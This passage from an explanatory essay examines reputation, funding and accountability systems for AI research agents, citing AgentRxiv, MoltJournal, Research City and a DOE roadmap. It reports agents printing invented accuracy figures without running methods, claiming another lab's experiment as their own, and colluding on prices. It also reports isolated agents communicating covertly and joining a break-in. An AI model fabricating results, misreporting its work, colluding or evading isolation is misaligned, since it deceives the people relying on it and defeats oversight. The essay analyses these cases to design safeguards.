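The unreliable agent in the table doubled its score by changing its name. An operator can also use many names at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, and have the agents praise one another. Suppose one person registers ten agents, and each reports two good results from each of the other nine. Every agent then has 18 good results and no bad ones, and scores 0.95. That is higher than the 0.86 that the reliable agent earned by doing real work.

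A dishonest agent can also do honest work until a fraud becomes worthwhile. An agent that gives 50 accurate answers to small requests scores 0.98, and if it then falsifies an important analysis, its score falls only to 0.96. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, but the buyer became suspicious just in time. Two of the men had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales.

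An honest agent's score can also mislead, because its operator may replace the model behind it. If an agent has 100 good results and its new model then fails five times in a row, the agent still scores 0.94. People change too, but rarely both suddenly and unnoticed.

### What the remedies cost newcomers

Every remedy for these problems makes life harder for some honest agents, and newcomers usually bear most of the cost.

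| Remedy | Problem | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust all newcomers | New names | Poor terms until it has a record |
| Charge for each identity | New and false names | Exclusion if it cannot pay |
| Allow one identifier for life | New and false names | No fresh start after an early mistake |
| Discount ratings from unknown raters | Mutual praise | No credit for work it does for other newcomers |
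| Give valuable jobs more weight | A good record spent on one fraud | Little credit for the small jobs it can get |
| Forget old results | Model changes | Early good work soon stops counting |

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a simple game to show why distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid. Two traders who cooperate earn 1 point each. A trader who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. When everyone trusts newcomers, a trader can cheat, change names and cheat again, earning 2 points each time.

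Established traders can discourage others from cheating and then changing names by treating newcomers badly at first. A trader that cheats gains one extra point, but if it then changes its name, it loses 1 point in its next deal with an established trader instead of earning 1. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying one's dues". They prove that, in a large population with free name changes and occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation. Everyone could instead agree to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, but then one mistake would end cooperation across the whole market.

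They also describe how suspicion affected an online support group for parents of premature babies. After a girl deceived the group for months with a false story, members agreed to provide information confirming that they were parents. The suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

Fees let established traders trust newcomers immediately, but they shut out people for whom the market is worth less than the fee. Some sites use slow registration instead, which wastes everyone's time and would hardly deter an agent that can fill in forms continuously. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. It need not reveal the person's name, but it prevents them from discarding a bad record and returning as a newcomer. For agents, the limit would have to apply to the operator, who could otherwise get more identifiers by creating more agents. The system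 would also need a trusted issuer, which open networks of agents still lack.

Jøsang and Ismail's discounting rule reduces the value of praise from unknown raters. If a rater has been right $r$ times and wrong $s$ times in the past, and reports $g$ good results and no bad ones, those results count as

$$g' = \frac{2\,r\,g}{(s+2)(g+2) + 2r}.$$

A rater with no record has $r = 0$, so its praise adds nothing. A report of 18 good results counts as about 5.6 good results if the rater has been right 18 times and wrong twice. The university has to base $r$ and $s$ on its own experience, because the ten agents that praise one another could also vouch for one another as raters.

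Giving valuable jobs more weight makes a large fraud more visible afterwards, which protects the next client but not the one the agent cheated. If each of the 50 small requests counts as 0.1 of a result and the important analysis counts as 10, the dishonest agent's score falls from 0.86 to 0.35.

Jøsang and Ismail make old results count for less by multiplying the existing totals by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.8, an agent with 100 good results scores 0.86, and five consecutive failures lower that to 0.38. But no agent can score above 0.86 at this setting, however long it has been reliable, and a dishonest agent's old frauds lose weight as quickly as its good work. The alternative is to restart the record whenever the model changes, but that gives operators a reason to hide their updates.

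### AgentRxiv and the first shared archives

What a platform rewards also affects how its research agents behave. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes an early platform, released in March 2025. It is a preprint server, a site for papers that nobody has formally reviewed. Agent laboratories upload their papers, and other laboratories can find and build on them immediately.

In the main test, agents tried to find prompts that would improve a small model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems. One laboratory raised the best accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2% over the course of 40 papers. When its agents couldn't read their earlier papers, progress stalled just below 74%. Three laboratories that shared their papers reached 79.8%, but they wrote 120 papers and cost about three times as much. These are the best of many results on the same problems, so some of the gains are probably luck.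 The single laboratory's best method also improved accuracy on three of four tests across five models, by 1.2% to 7.5% of the original scores, but slightly reduced it on the fourth.

AgentRxiv itself rewarded only uploading. Within each laboratory, though, a language model scored draft papers by the standards of a leading conference, and the highest-scoring draft went forward. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that this favoured papers with impressive results, whether or not the results were real. Some agents wrote programs that printed realistic accuracy figures from random numbers without running the method. People had to check the code and output behind every accuracy figure in the study. A paper cost only $3.11 on average to produce. On an open server without such checks, other laboratories could start building on an invented result within minutes.

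Archives for human research now also have to handle papers that take little effort to produce. arXiv, a large preprint server, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier (Avasthi, 2026). *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (Hahnel, 2026) reports that on 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month, which arXiv calls a stopgap. Avasthi objects that the limit ties the amount of published science to the time of volunteer moderators. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The limit reduces the number of submissions, but it treats careful and careless authors the same, and authors can get around it by having a colleague submit for them.

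*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) proposes that science stop counting papers. In a few weeks, one researcher with a few AI subscriptions can now produce material for more papers than a typical researcher in the same fields publishes in years. The paper concedes that nobody knows how to reward checking instead.

### Earning the right to publish

Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam created MoltJournal, which is meant to reward agents for checking each other's work. According to Torres, agents can earn publishing credits only by reviewing other papers, and an editor has to judge each review adequate. The journal has no editor-in-chief. Software enforces its five rules, and anyone can download a log of every submission, review and decision.

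The rule encourages agents to do work that AgentRxiv left to people. But it requires only an adequate review, and the Society of AI Scientists study showed that text-only reviews can be both very cheap and unreliable. MoltJournal could give more credit for criticisms confirmed by running the code, though that would take more computing and wouldn't suit papers without code.

Agents that share an owner could also praise one another's papers in reviews here. The public log would help outsiders notice this only if they can tell which agents share an owner. Assembling a varied review panel also requires knowing which model each reviewer uses. A journal for political science by agents lets authors declare their own model, and its *Submission guideline* calls misreporting "a reputation problem, not a technical gate". A damaged reputation is a weak penalty if an agent can register again, and it can't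 take effect until someone detects the false declaration.

### Competing for computing time

Experiments are more expensive than papers, so a platform can also influence agents by deciding whose experiments to fund. In October 2026, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, proposed that agents compete for computing time in much the same way that scientists compete for grants. They run a version called Research City, with some ten thousand agents. A few hundred of these are principal investigators, each of which leads a group of about a hundred agents on a funded project. Funding works as follows:

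1. A person, called the mayor, announces a research question, a budget and a time limit to chosen laboratories.
2. Each principal investigator in those laboratories writes a proposal or explains why it declines.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One assesses the method, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bold bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive computing time, and anything they don't use returns to the common pool.

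This system awards grants for promising plans, whereas AgentRxiv's laboratories favoured impressive results. A laboratory doesn't lose its grant if an experiment fails, so it has less reason to invent a success. Agents can also win grants to repeat or refute other laboratories' work. In one case, a laboratory that had no part in the original study rebuilt the experiment and reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other laboratories' tests of the underlying claim disagreed, and the mayor has opened a new call to settle the question. The papers have had no outside review, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with other arrangements that use the same amount of computing.

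A laboratory could still exploit the system by promising too much or by submitting many proposals. One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications or limiting the number per laboratory, but either measure could exclude newcomers with good ideas. Reputation is also a problem because early winners get more grants and so more chances to succeed. A lottery among proposals near the funding line would give unknown investigators a better chance, though it would sometimes fund the weaker proposal.

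To make collusion harder, the judges and applicants never exchange messages, but this may not be enough. In another study that Asaria and colleagues cite, AI agents that set prices kept them above competitive levels without communicating directly. Enforced rules seem to work better than instructions. In simulated markets, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% under enforced rules, while telling the agents not to collude brought no reliable improvement.

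Research City's own rules also had a gap. The platform kept each agent's identity separate but did not control what agents could see on the computers where all the laboratories ran their experiments. One agent found another laboratory's experiment there, treated it as its own earlier work and cited the results. Signed records linking each experiment to the laboratory that ran it could have exposed the false claim.

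### Good teamwork is not loyalty

In an August 2026 investigation cited by Asaria and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that many of them had joined a break-in at another company. The agents cooperated effectively, but not as their principal wanted. Agents can be helpful, dependable and honest towards one another and still all fail the people they work for.

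A reputation system that relies on ratings from other agents could have given the highest scores to the agents that contributed most to the break-in. Principals and the people affected by the agents' actions therefore need to supply at least some of the ratings. An agent that refuses to join its colleagues in something harmful should not lose reputation for being uncooperative.

Asaria and colleagues conclude that large groups of agents will organise themselves whether or not anyone plans it, so designers should provide the organisation. One incident is weak evidence for a general law, but it shows that agents meant to be kept separate may not stay separate.

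### Who answers for an agent's error

An agent's reputation score can inform the next client even if the agent doesn't care about it, but it can discourage bad conduct only if somebody suffers when it falls. That is normally the operator, who loses business. In one experiment that Asaria and colleagues cite, reputation helped sustain cooperation among agents from only one of three model families.

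Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that peer reviewers can trust a stranger's paper partly because they can question the author, and because a dishonest author risks their career. An agent has no career to lose, and though it will answer questions, its answers may not describe how it actually reached the result. Mo therefore wants research software to record every step automatically, as a substitute for the pressure that reputation and sanctions put on people. Mo also wants each paper to name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

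GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated research, already applies a simple version of this principle. Only people can be authors, and they must confirm that they have checked the work. They are equally responsible for it no matter how they produced it.

It is harder to say what a named person can reasonably check. Mo imagines a biology laboratory whose AI suggests 10,000 variants of a compound, 1% of which exploit flaws in the data. If the responsible scientist examines 50 at random, the chance of finding any of the 100 bad ones is only about 40%. Examining 300 raises the chance to about 95%, but finding one bad variant doesn't identify the others. Mo suggests automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full human review of high-stakes claims. Mo acknowledges that the extra infrastructure and paperwork could favour wealthy institutions, and suggests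 subsidies and gradual adoption.

Mo also argues that AI cannot solve the problem by checking AI, because each checker would need checking too, and only human judgement can end the process. That argument is too pessimistic where a proof checker or a new measurement can expose the error, although people still have to choose the right test.

In the migraine example, the researchers who publish the analysis would be accountable to readers for relying on it. A contract could settle what the laboratory owes the university, but without one this is less clear. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues write in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) that accountability becomes diffuse when agents act across institutions, and that liability for failures remains unresolved.

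Their report, a two-year roadmap published in July 2026 from research sponsored by the US Department of Energy, argues that scientists can now produce candidate discoveries faster than they can verify them. One of its examples is A-Lab, the automated materials laboratory whose results other researchers questioned. A published correction has since withdrawn A-Lab's claim that the compounds were new to science, and removed one compound that had leaked from the training data.

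The roadmap's main rule is that an agent's freedom should match the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and should grow only as auditable evidence of its reliability accumulates. For example, an agent might repeat a cheap simulation without asking but need approval to use up the last sample of a rare material. This offers some protection against an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high, because a good record on simulations wouldn't by itself entitle it to use the sample. For actions with serious consequences, the roadmap also calls for checks against measurements the agent does not control.

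Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want laboratories to treat models like scientific instruments, with recorded versions and regular evaluation, and not to replace them silently during a project. A track record could then belong to a particular version of an agent. They also set four new milestones:

| Milestone | Target |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation throughout an experiment | First year |
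| A benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency | First year |
| Safety screening where digital designs become physical experiments | First year |
| Agent identity and governance across institutions | Second year |

The roadmap is not binding, and its timetable may be optimistic. The new report lists none of the 14 milestones in the group's 2025 roadmap as fully achieved, six as partly achieved, seven as open and one as reframed. The shared identity and governance that a university and an outside laboratory would need are due last, by about mid-2028.
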